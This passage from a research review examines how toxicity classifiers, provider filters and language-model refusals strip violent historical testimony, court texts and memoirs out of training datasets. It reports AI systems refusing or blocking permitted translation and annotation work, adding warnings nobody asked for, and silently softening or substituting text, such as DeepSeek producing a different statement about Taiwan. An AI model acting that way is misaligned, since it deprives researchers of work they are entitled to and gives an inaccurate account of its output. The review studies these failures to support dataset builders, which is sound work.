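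The two published examples of text with a violence score of 3 also suggest that the historical data is contaminated. One describes a plot by a man who was "radicalized online", so it can hardly come from an old newspaper. The other is a purported Jesuit oath to exterminate heretics, which runs straight into the sentence "I can't fulfill that request." A language model evidently refused to process it at an earlier stage, perhaps during the correction of scanning errors, and the refusal became part of the data. Two examples are too few to show how common such contamination is, but a search for standard refusal phrases would have found the second.

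### Celadon

Running Llama over an entire corpus would be slow, so Arnett and colleagues used its labels to train a much smaller classifier, Celadon. It has a shared base that processes the passage and five outputs, or "heads", one for each dimension. On the same hardware, Celadon scored 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, while Llama took 205 minutes.

Most of the labelled passages scored 0 on everything. To give Celadon enough examples of toxic text, the researchers left out many of these and trained it on about 640,000 passages, roughly half of which had at least one score above 0. In this sample, 36% of passages scored above 0 for violence. The rate among all 2 million passages must be lower, because the ones left out scored 0 on everything, so 36% is not the rate in the archives.

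Celadon's weighted accuracy for violence was 0.745. This is the average of its success rates on passages that Llama had scored 0, 1, 2 and 3:

| Llama's violence score | Share to which Celadon gave the same score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 69% |

The weighting prevents a classifier from doing well just by guessing the most common score. For disability, a classifier could be right about 98% of the time by always answering 0.

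Most of Celadon's errors were small. When it misjudged a passage that Llama had scored 1, 2 or 3, it most often scored it one point too low. However, it gave a violence score above 0 to about 13,000 test passages that Llama had scored 0, and a score of 0 to about 5,100 that Llama had scored above 0. The imbalance would be greater in a real archive, where more of the passages are harmless.

These figures measure agreement with Llama, not with people. If Llama scored an objective report of a killing as 2, the test counts a 2 from Celadon as correct. The test therefore cannot show how many accounts of atrocities Celadon scores too high. A dataset builder could estimate that number much better by testing Celadon on a few hundred passages of testimony labelled by historians.

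### Adding up the scores

Arnett and colleagues add the five scores and sort passages into three groups. A passage counts as non-toxic if its total is 3 or less and no score is above 2. It is mildly toxic if its total is between 4 and 6, or if one score is 3 and the rest are 0. It is toxic if its total is 7 or more. Under the team's plan, a language model writes a content warning for mildly toxic passages and rewrites the most toxic ones.

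| Scores above 0 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Violence 2 | 2 | No treatment |
| Violence 3 | 3 | Mild |
| Violence 2, race 2 | 4 | Mild |
| Violence 3, race 2, religion 2 | 7 | Toxic |

The rule makes sense for propaganda, since a pamphlet that attacks several groups and calls for violence is worse than one that does only one of these things. For testimony, it can perversely rate an account as more toxic because the witness also reports the perpetrators' insults. Suppose one witness says, "The soldiers shot forty men at the mill," and a second adds that the soldiers cursed the men's religion and called them an inferior race. If Celadon gives both accounts a 3 for violence, and also gives the second a 2 for race and a 2 for religion, it classes the first as mild and the second as toxic.

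On the written scale, the second witness should score 0 for race and religion, because she reports the soldiers' beliefs without sharing them. But classifiers often fail to make this distinction, as Gligorić and colleagues found with replies to hate speech. Llama's prompt singles out violence against marginalised groups, which may add to the problem. An account that identifies the victims as members of a persecuted group can therefore be treated more harshly than one that doesn't, although the victims' identity may be the main evidence that the killing was persecution. Arnett and colleagues did not test such pairs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

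A news item can also receive a high score because of unrelated text in the same passage. One of the 15 human-labelled passages combines three unrelated newspaper items, including a report that more than 40,000 Jews fleeing persecution were stranded in Germany. The annotators gave the passage a 3 for race because another item described the Osage, a Native American people, in terms of "diluted" blood. Under the sum rule, the whole passage, including the report on the refugees, would be classed as mildly toxic. Splitting newspaper pages into articles before scoring them would avoid this.

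The researchers chose lenient cut-offs because they consider over-correction almost as harmful as under-correction. Removing too much would destroy the historical context that makes the collection valuable, and digitised historical text is much scarcer than web text, so the losses are harder to replace. They allowed single scores of 2 to pass because they expected both Llama and Celadon to be oversensitive. They also expect other users to adjust the cut-offs. For a collection of testimony, it might be sensible to apply the rule only to the four dimensions other than violence.

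*Common Corpus* reports using Celadon to filter harmful content before release. It also warns that the classifier may not work well on web text without adaptation. A project that combines old memoirs with recent online reports may therefore need two classifiers, each with its own set of cut-offs.

### Commercial filters on encyclopedia articles

OpenAI offers developers a moderation endpoint, a service that scores text for categories such as violence, hate and sexual content and indicates whether to flag it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tested it with a system called AI Watchman. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. Most of the topics came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 were subjects that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web.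 Because Wikipedia's style is neutral, any flag would probably be due to the subject rather than the tone.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 2.4% of the Wikipedia pages, or about 75, and 81.5% of the flags were for violence. Under OpenAI's published policy, extremely graphic violence is undesirable but neutral descriptions in context are not. Yet the flagged pages included one on human rights violations in Turkmenistan and a biography of Joe Biden that described the car accident in which his first wife and daughter died. Dai and colleagues assumed that Wikipedia articles need little or no moderation and did not have people judge each flag, so 2.4% is not a measured error rate. Testimony is usually more vivid than an encyclopedia, so the endpoint would probably flag more of it.

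The endpoint flagged 5.2% of the pages on the Chinese topics, the highest rate for any category, and violence was again the most common reason. Pages about peasant rebellions and the enforcement of the one-child policy may describe more violence than pages about the economy, which could explain the high rate without any political bias on OpenAI's part. Whatever the cause, removing every flagged page would leave a dataset with less about repression in China.

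DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, showed a much larger difference. The researchers asked it to repeat each page, once in English and once in Chinese translation. It refused about 2.6% of all pages but 30.9% of those on the Chinese topics, which include the persecution of the Uyghurs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 4.9% of the same pages, and GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

Models sometimes replace a text instead of refusing to repeat it, which is harder to detect. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it once produced a different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". They did not count such substitutions in the refusal rates. They identified refusals by error codes and a list of stock phrases, such as "I can't comply with", and had to write an almost entirely new list when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1. Comparing each output with its source would catch substitutions that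 a list of phrases misses.

Results can also change without notice. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, and Dai and colleagues could not establish why. The moderation endpoint was stable between announced updates, but 92 pages were classified differently at different times, probably because the comparison included an older version. If two halves of an archive are processed a month apart, they may therefore be filtered differently.

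*Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) found far fewer refusals. The audit ran 40,800 tests on six models, including DeepSeek-V3, and the models declined to discuss restricted books in only 0.07% of cases. The books had been challenged over subjects such as sexuality, race and religion. However, a model that readily answers questions about a war memoir may still refuse to reproduce a page of it.

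## When a language model declines to translate or annotate accounts of violence

When a dataset builder uses a language model to translate a memoir or label an interview, the model, or the company that runs it, may decline to process a passage. The builder has less control over this than over a toxicity classifier, which they can choose, test and adjust by changing its cut-off score. In studies of real accounts of violence, the share of passages lost ranged from almost none to more than two-thirds, depending largely on the model.

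### How a refusal differs from a provider block

When a researcher asks a commercial service to translate a page of a war diary into English, the company's filter may score the page before the model processes it. If the page passes, the model generates an answer, and the filter may score that too. A provider block can happen at either check, while a refusal happens between them, when the model generates an apology or an objection instead of a translation.

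Refusals come from training, so they persist even when a researcher runs the model on a private computer. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and the models also decline some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Companies report blocks in different ways. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), an audit of models' safety policies, includes a case in which Microsoft's Azure service returned an error before the model generated anything. The researchers counted it as a refusal but attributed it to the provider's filter. Gemini's filter deletes the text of a blocked answer and returns a code for the reason, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*.

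Anthropic's service uses the word "refusal" for what appears to be a provider block. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) examined 305 responses with that label on one set of medical questions. Of these, 266 had no text, which suggests that a filter acted before the model answered, and the other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning. Anthropic's documentation described an older model taking over after a refusal, but this did not happen in any of the 1,945 cases that the researchers logged. A project that relied on the substitute would have had gaps in its data.

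A model can leave out material without returning an error or a refusal. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues distinguish complete refusals from "soft moderation", meaning partial, evasive or false answers. They put 1,118 sensitive questions and statements to 15 models in 13 languages and collected more than 700,000 replies. Soft moderation affected 14.3% of the replies in German contexts and 24.9% in Zulu ones. They chose text likely to provoke moderation and did not ask for translations, so these rates would not apply to an archive.

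Existing classifiers missed much of the soft moderation, so Lipphardt and colleagues trained their own. They also found that moderated replies were on average about half as long as the others. A translation should be roughly as long as its source, so a project could flag unusually short ones for a person to check.

### How Gemini's filter scores a passage

Google's adjustable filter for Gemini has four harm categories:

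- **Hate speech:** harmful comments about a person's identity.
- **Harassment:** threatening, bullying or abusive comments aimed at another person.
- **Sexually explicit content:** references to sexual acts, or other lewd material.
- **Dangerous content:** text that promotes harmful goods, services or activities, or helps people obtain them.

None of the four definitions covers violence as such. A prisoner's description of a beating should pass, since it doesn't abuse anyone or help anyone commit a beating.

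The filter gives a passage two scores between 0 and 1 in each category. *Probability* is how likely the passage is to be harmful in that way, and *severity* is how serious the harm would be. Google sorts each score into one of four levels: negligible, low, medium or high. The customer chooses the level at which the filter blocks a passage.

Under the default method, if the customer sets the level at medium, the filter blocks any passage whose probability or severity score is medium or high. A passage with low severity can therefore still be blocked if its probability of belonging to the category is high enough. In an example from Google's documentation, the filter blocks a text that scores 0.95 for probability and 0.43 for severity in the dangerous content category, which it rates as high and medium.

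Customers cannot switch off every filter. Google's *Safety settings* lists child safety among the "core harms" that the service always blocks. Another fixed filter blocks sensitive personal information, and a citation filter can block an answer that may recite an existing source. These protections are reasonable, but they might also affect a prisoner register with identity numbers or a long extract from a published memoir.

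### Osman Agha's memoir

Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on the memoir of Osman Agha, an Ottoman subject whom Austria held as a prisoner of war for 11 years in the late seventeenth century. Osman Agha finished the memoir in 1724, and the only known manuscript is in the British Library. Tekgürler gave the model one sentence at a time to translate into English, tried each untranslated sentence a second time, and then repeated the whole test with a German translation published in 1954.

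| | Ottoman Turkish | German |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences sent | 755 | 1,699 |
| Untranslated after the first pass | 208 (28%) | 363 (21%) |
| Blocked after the second pass | 174 (23%) | 327 (19%) |

The second pass used the same prompt and recovered 34 Ottoman and 36 German sentences. A project that sends each passage only once will lose some text that a retry would have recovered.

The filter blocked nearly as large a share of the German text as of the Ottoman Turkish. This suggests that the blocks were not simply due to Ottoman Turkish being an extinct language with few digital texts. If they were, German, which is common online, should have passed almost untouched. Blocks that combined hate speech, dangerous content and harassment were also more common near the beginning of the story, where enemy forces capture Osman Agha, and near the end, where he escapes in disguise. Errors caused only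 by an unfamiliar language would probably have been spread more evenly.

Tekgürler also counted the categories behind each block. Many sentences triggered more than one, so the percentages here add up to more than 100:

| Category | Ottoman blocks | German blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 130 (75%) | 184 (56%) |
| Hate speech | 58 (33%) | 74 (23%) |
| Sexually explicit | 50 (29%) | 138 (42%) |
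| Dangerous content | 41 (24%) | 79 (24%) |

The memoir includes love affairs as well as war, and the filter blocked some sentences only for being sexually explicit. Without those, it blocked 18% of the Ottoman sentences and 13% of the German ones. Content seems to be the main cause of the blocking, but this wider gap between the languages means there may be others. The Ottoman text has about half as many sentences as the German, so each is longer on average and more likely to contain something that triggers the filter.

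Language certainly mattered in one sentence, the only one to trigger all four categories. In it, a captor beats Osman Agha and has him taken to a blacksmith's workshop for shackles, then to jail. The filter gave the sentence a severity of 0.637 for sexually explicit content. Tekgürler attributes this score to the word *kerhâne*, which meant a workplace in Ottoman Turkish but means a brothel in modern Turkish. With the adjustable filter off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge", so the filter evidently could not use context that the model could. No German sentence triggered all four categories, which fits this explanation.

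Another blocked sentence describes Austrian soldiers robbing and murdering Muslims. Osman Agha saw mounted officers shoot several of their own men to stop the attacks, but the rest carried on. The filter gave the sentence low severity scores, 0.282 for harassment and 0.357 for hate speech, but blocked it because the probability was above 60% in both categories. The sentence contains no abusive comment. The filter may have responded to the mention of the victims' religion, which a historian needs to know to understand the killings.

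Without that sentence, a reader of the translation would lose both the murders and the officers' attempt to stop them. The gap might also be hard to notice. Tekgürler points out that mistranslations are easy to spot, whereas a program may treat a block as an error and move on to the next sentence. A model that translates other passages well may still block some. In preliminary tests of eleven systems, Gemini 1.5 came second on a standard measure of similarity to the published English translation.

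### Interviews with men who survived shootings

Quality scores also failed to reveal losses in a study of spoken testimony. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence in the Washington, DC, area. The interviews dated from 2013 to 2015 and averaged about 11,500 words. Human researchers had already marked 41 themes in them, which they merged into 11 broader ones, such as masculinity and feelings about retaliation.

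The team tested whether small, free models could find the same themes. They ran two versions of Meta's Llama, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on university servers. No commercial provider was involved, so the losses came from the models' own refusals. The researchers ran the task 118 times, varying the model, the prompt and how they divided the transcripts.

The models refused an average of 44% of the requests in a run, but the rate varied widely between set-ups, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. In some cases they skipped up to 65% of a man's account. The most common reason given for refusing was that descriptions of the shootings were too graphic. Some refusals cited content that "promotes or glorifies violence", although the men were describing violence that others had done to them.

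The models almost always refused passages containing a racial slur that the men used without hostility. The word list used to filter C4 likewise removed far more documents in African American English than in other varieties, so a speaker's dialect can reduce the retention rate at more than one stage. The models also often refused passages about race and sexual activity, two subjects that the original interviews were meant to explore.

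Zhu and colleagues measured quality by the share of the 11 human themes that the model also found, which averaged 71%, and the share of the model's themes that matched any human theme, which averaged 10%. Both scores correlated only weakly with the refusal rate (between −0.2 and 0.2), so runs with many refusals did not reliably score worse than runs with few.

A model can refuse many excerpts without lowering the first score. If 40 excerpts concern retaliation and the model refuses 30 of them, it can still find the theme in the other 10. The best runs found all 11 themes. The second score is calculated only from themes that the model produced, so a refused excerpt has no direct effect on it. These refusals might change a summary of the main themes very little, but a training dataset would lose 30 excerpts, perhaps including the only one in which a man explains why he decided against revenge.

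Checks that cover only finished output have the same problem, including the scoring of question-and-answer pairs in *GeopoliticalQA*, because a refused passage produces no pair to score. It is better to score every input, including those the model refuses. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused to translate social media posts that it classed as offensive or harmful, which was one reason for its poor translation scores.

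Researchers can lose this signal by removing refused items before they calculate a score. In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a study of how well models predict people's emotional reactions to images, Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked pictures of corpses, mutilation and a bloodied child, while GPT-4.1 blocked only sexually explicit ones. The researchers compared all the models again on a reduced set of images, which made the comparison fair but left the most violent images out of the new scores.

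The low correlations in the firearm study call for some caution. The runs differed in many ways besides refusals, and differences in prompts and transcript division may have hidden a real effect of refusals on quality. The researchers also used software to match the models' themes with the human ones and checked only samples by hand. Both models were small and came from one developer.

### Newer models and harder passages

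The age and make of a model can matter more than the text. For accounts of crime, the clearest comparison comes from Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. They took 1,652 paragraphs from the factual sections of 200 Swiss criminal judgments and asked four small models to extract the key information. In some tests the prompt also stated that the user was legal counsel working for a national supreme court. These are the refusal rates in English:

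| Model | No role stated | Supreme court role stated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 69.0% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B is also the larger of the two models in the firearm study, so the 44% refusal rate in that study may reflect an old and unusually cautious model family more than anything about survivors' testimony. Some of the study's prompts also gave the model the role of an anthropologist and explained the purpose of the work. This differs from a user claiming to work for a court, but the Swiss results show that a professional explanation can increase refusals.

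The effect also depends on language. When the prompt stated the court role, Apertus, a Swiss model, refused 19.3% of the paragraphs in French but only 2.5% in German. A multilingual archive could therefore lose more accounts in one language than in another, even if the events and the wording were equivalent.

Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, tested larger models on much harder text. They searched Swiss criminal rulings for sensitive passages, using the list of "bad words" that developers had used to filter C4. They chose the 100 most severe of 648 candidates. About 89% concerned sexual offences or offences against minors, and the rest physical violence. Five models then translated and summarised the passages in four languages.

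| Model | Refused to translate | Added a warning to the translation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% |

Gemma almost never refused, but it added a warning or other disclaimer to more than a quarter of its translations, and to 41% of those into English. If these translations were used as training data, Gemma's comment that a passage is disturbing could be mistaken for the witness's own words. A model trained on many such translations might also learn to add moral comments to factual accounts. Refusal counts alone would not show this change in how the dataset portrays events.

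Asking for a summary instead of a translation raised GPT-OSS's refusal rate to 14.7%. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of those into German. The team sent every prompt three times and attributed about 27% of the variation in results to randomness. Tekgürler similarly found that some sentences succeeded on a second attempt.

Wuhrmann and colleagues warn against reading their figures as failure rates for ordinary court work, because they deliberately chose the worst passages. A typical war memoir would probably cause fewer refusals, while a collection of testimony about torture or sexual violence might produce rates closer to theirs. Most mainstream models also refused to translate some of the test passages, so the team used one with weaker safeguards.

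Low overall refusal rates can also hide losses concentrated in particular subjects. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of 20 models on the military law of war, found refusal rates of no more than 1.7%. The refusals tended to concern high-stakes subjects, such as the treatment of detainees and the conditions for opening fire. The test used questions about rules, not accounts of events, but if the pattern also holds for accounts, a dataset could retain more than 98% of its passages and still lose many of those about prisoners.

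*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* reports even narrower blocking by the two Chinese providers, traced to three of 1,024 randomly chosen paragraphs. One was about Taiwanese frigates. The others were about Luo Longji, an intellectual whom the Chinese authorities purged in the Anti-Rightist Campaign, and Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom they detained in 2019. Moonshot's filter blocked all three, and Z.ai's blocked at least the paragraph on Cheng. That paragraph mentions a prostitution charge, which Cheng denies, so a sexual keyword may have triggered the block. Losing three paragraphs hardly affects an encyclopedia, but it could be serious for a collection about political persecution in China.

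Newer models do not always bring fewer blocks, either. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, compared 20 models, and all 3,696 provider blocks came from four versions of Claude:

| Model | Share of items blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% |

Anthropic almost always cited its restrictions on harmful cybersecurity content as the reason, so the figures cannot be used to predict how Claude would handle a war diary. But they show that a filter for one danger can stop a large amount of unrelated work. The rates were lower in the later versions, but still far too high to assume that a new model will process everything.

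Gemini has also changed. Its adjustable filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 23% loss in the Osman Agha study is not a reliable estimate for current versions. This default doesn't guarantee that the model will accept violent material, though, because 2.5 Flash blocked the violent images. A short trial on the most violent pages of an archive would be better evidence than a published rate or a default setting.

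### Why chat and translation call for different safeguards

In chat, a provider has good reason to block a request for advice on hunting a human being, which is the prompt that Azure stopped. Wuhrmann and colleagues also consider refusals and warnings normal for their severe passages when the setting is not criminal law. A member of the public who pastes in an account of abuse may benefit from a warning or a helpline number, but a court clerk needs the account itself.

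Tekgürler argues that translation and chat are different tasks. A translator repeats what someone else has written, so the violence is already in the source. Google promotes Gemini for translation, but Tekgürler found no explanation of how its safety settings were meant to apply to that use. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) suggests that developers can treat the tasks differently. It reports that Llama 3, trained to be a safe assistant, declined to translate some toxic text, while a model fine-tuned for translation refused less often in every language tested.

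A complete exemption for translation would still be risky. Translating a recruitment pamphlet or a bomb manual makes it available to new readers, and a provider usually cannot verify whether the request comes from an archive or from someone who wants to use the text. An exemption is much easier to justify for texts that depict violence than for texts that endorse it or explain how to commit it, but Gemini's handling of the text about the murdered Muslims shows that a filter may not distinguish between these kinds of text.

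Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson, of the University of Leeds, report in *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI ‘censorship’* that Gemini Advanced stopped partway through digitising a Nazi document. In another case, an AI system flagged the word "genocide" on a poster for a genocide studies conference and suggested "G Studies" instead. Both accounts are anecdotes, without prompts or failure rates. Gemini's only explanation was that it could not complete the task, so the cause might have been a refusal, a provider block or an ordinary technical fault.

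Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson accept that companies need to restrict what their models discuss, but they want developers to publish their filtering criteria and let verified researchers override a block. An override could help an archive that uses a commercial service, where the provider can change the filter for one customer. It would not have helped with the firearm interviews, because those refusals came from models already running on the university's own servers.

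## Generating new training examples from texts about conflict

A translation has one output for each passage, so a project can find gaps by counting. Counting helps less when a model writes new material, because the number of outputs varies even when nothing is left out. If one report yields twenty questions and another yields three, the second report may be short, or the model may have written nothing about its most violent pages.

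### Turning reports into questions and answers

The clearest published account of the process is *GeopoliticalQA*, which Solopova and colleagues released in October 2026. Of their 415 reports on conflict and security, 413 yielded usable text, and almost all date from 2022 or later. Software split the text into 55,353 short chunks. A version of Google's Gemma 4 then processed each report in three steps:

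1. **Profile.** A search tool runs eight standard queries on the report, covering subjects such as key findings, actors, locations and risks, and returns the best four chunks for each. From these, Gemma writes a profile of what the report can and cannot answer.
2. **Questions.** Gemma receives the same chunks, the profile and a list of 16 kinds of analyst, such as "Military Analyst". It picks the analysts whose fields the text covers and writes up to 20 questions for them.
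3. **Answers.** The search tool finds the eight chunks that best match each question. Gemma answers from those alone and cites them, or replies that the context is insufficient.

This produced 5,525 pairs, about 13 per report.

Violent material can drop out at every step without an open refusal. The eight queries return at most 32 chunks, while the average report has 134. None of the queries is about victims, so an appendix of witness statements may never reach the model, although the queries on timelines and figures may find casualty counts. The instructions for writing questions also treat two questions as duplicates if they differ only by one listed value. This prevents padding, but a report on killings in twelve villages could end up with a question about only one of them. In the last step, a reply of "insufficient context" could be a refusal that looks like an ordinary gap in the source.

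The team ran Gemma on its own hardware so that false refusals by commercial services would not bias the dataset towards "safe" documents. Gemma was a reasonable choice because two other Gemma 4 models refused very few passages in the Swiss court tests.

However, Solopova and colleagues say only that commercial filters refused "a portion" of the material, and they did not report processing the same documents both ways, so the size of the bias they avoided is unknown. Questions for an "Atrocity Crimes Analyst" make up 2.5% of the dataset, or about 138 pairs. That low share may reflect the mix of sources, since only 33 of the 415 reports came from humanitarian or human rights publishers, but there is no count of how many reports describe atrocities.

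Other projects keep the commercial model and drop any text it refuses to process. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes a dataset that pairs hateful texts with milder versions. Its developers chose GPT-4o mini because it refused fewer texts than GPT-4o in early tests. They then removed the texts it still refused to rephrase, reasoning that these might be meaningless or too toxic to repair. This reasoning is doubtful because the two models refused different numbers of texts, so another model might have rephrased some of those removed.

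### Paraphrasing violent passages from Plutarch

Abdelhalim and Regneri wanted more violent text to train a classifier that finds violence in ancient writing. Their training set, taken from English translations of Plutarch's biographies, had 1,732 non-violent passages but only 332 violent ones. They used an OpenAI model to write three paraphrases of each passage, then tested two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on 500 other passages, 129 of them violent.

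| Classifier and training data | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, originals only | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| BERT, originals and paraphrases | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| RoBERTa, originals only | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa, originals and paraphrases | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Precision is the share of flagged passages that are violent, recall is the share of violent passages that the classifier finds, and the F1 score combines the two. Adding the paraphrases to the training data reduced the number of violent passages BERT missed from about 28 of 129 to about one. RoBERTa also found nearly all of them but raised more false alarms, and the change in its F1 score was not statistically significant. The comparison did not include a version that repeated each original four times, so some of BERT's gain may have come from extra training rather than new wording.

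This project does not seem to have lost any passages to refusals. The number of violent passages grew from 332 to 1,328 and the number of others from 1,732 to 6,928, exactly fourfold in both cases, so the model evidently paraphrased every passage, though perhaps not on the first attempt. Plutarch is famous and his wars are ancient, so a model might refuse more often when given a memoir of a recent massacre.

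The published example shows that paraphrasing can also change what a text says happened. In the original, the Greeks "harry" the Persian king's country, but the paraphrases have them "pillage" it, "wreak havoc" across it and "raid" it. All three can help a classifier learn to recognise violence, but they give a model that is supposed to learn what happened three different claims. The difference can matter legally, because pillage is a war crime while a raid may be lawful.

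### Inventing reports and images

A model can also write about violence without a source passage. Halterman (2023), in *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis*, did this with GPT-2, a 2019 model that continues a given text. OpenAI had not trained it to refuse requests, so it could be used to write about violent subjects.

In one experiment, Halterman trained GPT-2 further on about 20,000 tweets about the fighting in Ukraine and used it to write new ones. Twitter's rules limited the sharing of real tweets, but people could label the invented ones and share them freely. Halterman used the labelled tweets to train a tool to pick out the names of weapons, and about 300 invented tweets worked as well as 200 real ones.

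That result depended on careful tuning. Halterman tried 56 combinations of settings and chose the one whose tweets a classifier was least able to distinguish from real ones. Without this step, the tool needed about 500 invented tweets to match the 200 real ones.

The other experiment dealt with the rarity of violent events in the news. If 0.5% of stories describe police violence, someone has to read about 20,000 stories to find 100 examples. Halterman instead wrote headlines about attacks and had GPT-2 write the articles. The "assault" category included military attacks, kidnapping, torture and ethnic cleansing.

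Halterman tested the resulting classifiers on real news. Invented articles labelled by people were about as useful as real ones up to a training set of around 50 articles, after which the real ones were better. Training on 35,000 invented articles without human labels, on the assumption that each article matched its headline, worked at least as well as training on the labelled invented ones.

Invented articles can teach a model to recognise a report of an airstrike, but not facts about real airstrikes, such as which village was hit. One of the generated tweets attributes a statement about war to the president of Belarus. Halterman warns that such text is unsuitable for answering factual questions and recommends keeping a disclaimer on every stored copy until just before training. If invented articles were added to a general history corpus, they would restore its share of violent text by describing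 events that never happened.

A newer chat model might not generate much violence. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found that war was far less visible in GPT-4o-mini's Israeli stories than in its Palestinian ones, and that the Israeli stories kept it in the background. The paper conjectures that filtered training data or later safety training may be responsible.

Generated images have helped investigators find real evidence of war crimes. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) describes how the human rights organisation Mnemonic wanted software to search the Syrian Archive's 350,000 hours of video for cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs. Mnemonic could not find enough pictures to train the software, so VFRAME, a computer vision group, made 10,000 computer-generated images of the weapon and its blast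 sites. Trained on these images, the software narrowed down the video, and people checked the matches. This worked partly because a munition has a known shape that a designer can copy, while a survivor's account has no equivalent.

### How unequal acceptance changes the shares

Even a generator that accepts most violent passages can change the balance of a dataset. Suppose a collection has 1,000 passages, 300 of them violent. The generator accepts 70% of the violent passages and 98% of the rest, and writes three paraphrases of each passage it accepts. Violent passages make up 30% of the original collection, but only about 23% of the paraphrases (630 of 2,688) are based on them.

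| | Violent | Other | Violent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Accepted passages | 210 | 686 | 23.4% |
| Paraphrases | 630 | 2,058 | 23.4% |
| Originals and paraphrases combined | 930 | 2,758 | 25.2% |

Although the number of violent texts has tripled, their share has fallen from 30% to 25.2%, or to 23.4% if the project trains only on the paraphrases. A project that tracks only totals would see an improvement and miss this decline.

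In the general formula, p is the original share of violent passages, a is the acceptance rate for violent passages, b is the acceptance rate for other passages, and k is the number of paraphrases per accepted passage.

Violent share of the generated text = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Violent share of the combined set = p(1 + ka) / (p(1 + ka) + (1 − p)(1 + kb))

The first formula does not include k, so writing more paraphrases leaves the share in the generated text at 23.4%. More paraphrases do bring the combined share closer to that figure. With ten instead of three, the combined share would be 24.1%.

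The shares depend on the ratio of a to b. If a generator refuses half of the violent passages and half of the others, the violent share stays at 30%, but the generated text covers only half of the passages.

If the acceptance rates stay the same, a second round makes the imbalance worse. The violent share falls to 21.0% if the project sends the whole combined set through the generator again, and to 17.9% if it keeps only the paraphrases and sends those through.

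These second-round figures may be too pessimistic, because a model that has accepted a passage will probably accept its own paraphrase of it. In the extreme case, if the model refuses the same 90 violent passages and 14 others both times and accepts everything else, the combined share falls only to 23.9%. But each accepted passage then exists in 16 versions and each refused one in a single version, so some killings would appear in the training set 16 times as often as others.

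The project could restore the 30% share by writing an average of 4.2 paraphrases of each accepted violent passage instead of three. This would correct the total but still leave out the content of the 90 refused passages, which are likely to include the most graphic.

Real acceptance rates can be much closer together. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, asked small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to retell 2,000 news articles as short stories. The models declined 3.8% of articles about harmful events, which ranged from fraud and disasters to massacres, and 3.4% of articles about neutral subjects such as trade and sport. At these rates, the share of violent texts would hardly change. But Claude Haiku 4.5 made 72 of the 74 refusals, declining about 11% of the articles it received. Each article went to only one model, so the declined articles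 have no story.

### When the passage survives but its detail does not

A generator may return a milder or vaguer version of a passage even when no curator has instructed it to tone the passage down. This *softening* causes a different loss than refusal does, because the dataset still contains a text about the event.

The most direct measurement concerns slurs and obscenities. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase 23,347 sentences from the web three times each, with no instruction about style. The model refused 232 of the 70,041 requests, so counting refusals would give a retention rate of 99.7%.

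Linguists then labelled a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which. Only 37.9% of the derogatory sentences were still derogatory after paraphrasing, and 15.6% of the taboo ones were still taboo. In one case, the model replaced a homophobic slur with "individual".

These sentences were not accounts of war, so the percentages may not apply to a plain description of a shooting. They are more relevant to insults that witnesses quote. A guard's slur may be the evidence that he chose his victims for their religion or ethnicity, and a paraphrase that replaces the slur with "individual" removes that evidence.

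Asking another language model to check for softening may not help. Ferrara and colleagues had six small models label the same sentences, and several tended to give the paraphrase the same label as the original. The best of the six agreed with the linguists only 52% of the time.

Softened examples may also be less useful for training. *ToxiGAN* (2026) compared methods of enlarging datasets for toxicity classifiers. Text from models like GPT-4o did not consistently work better than older methods, such as translating a sentence into another language and back. The paper suggests that safety training prevents the models from writing examples that are toxic enough.

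For accounts of real events, the best evidence comes from Park and colleagues. Their models wrote a summary of each article and a story of about 200 words told by an assigned narrator, such as a survivor, a perpetrator or a neutral observer. Two other models then compared each summary and story with the source article.

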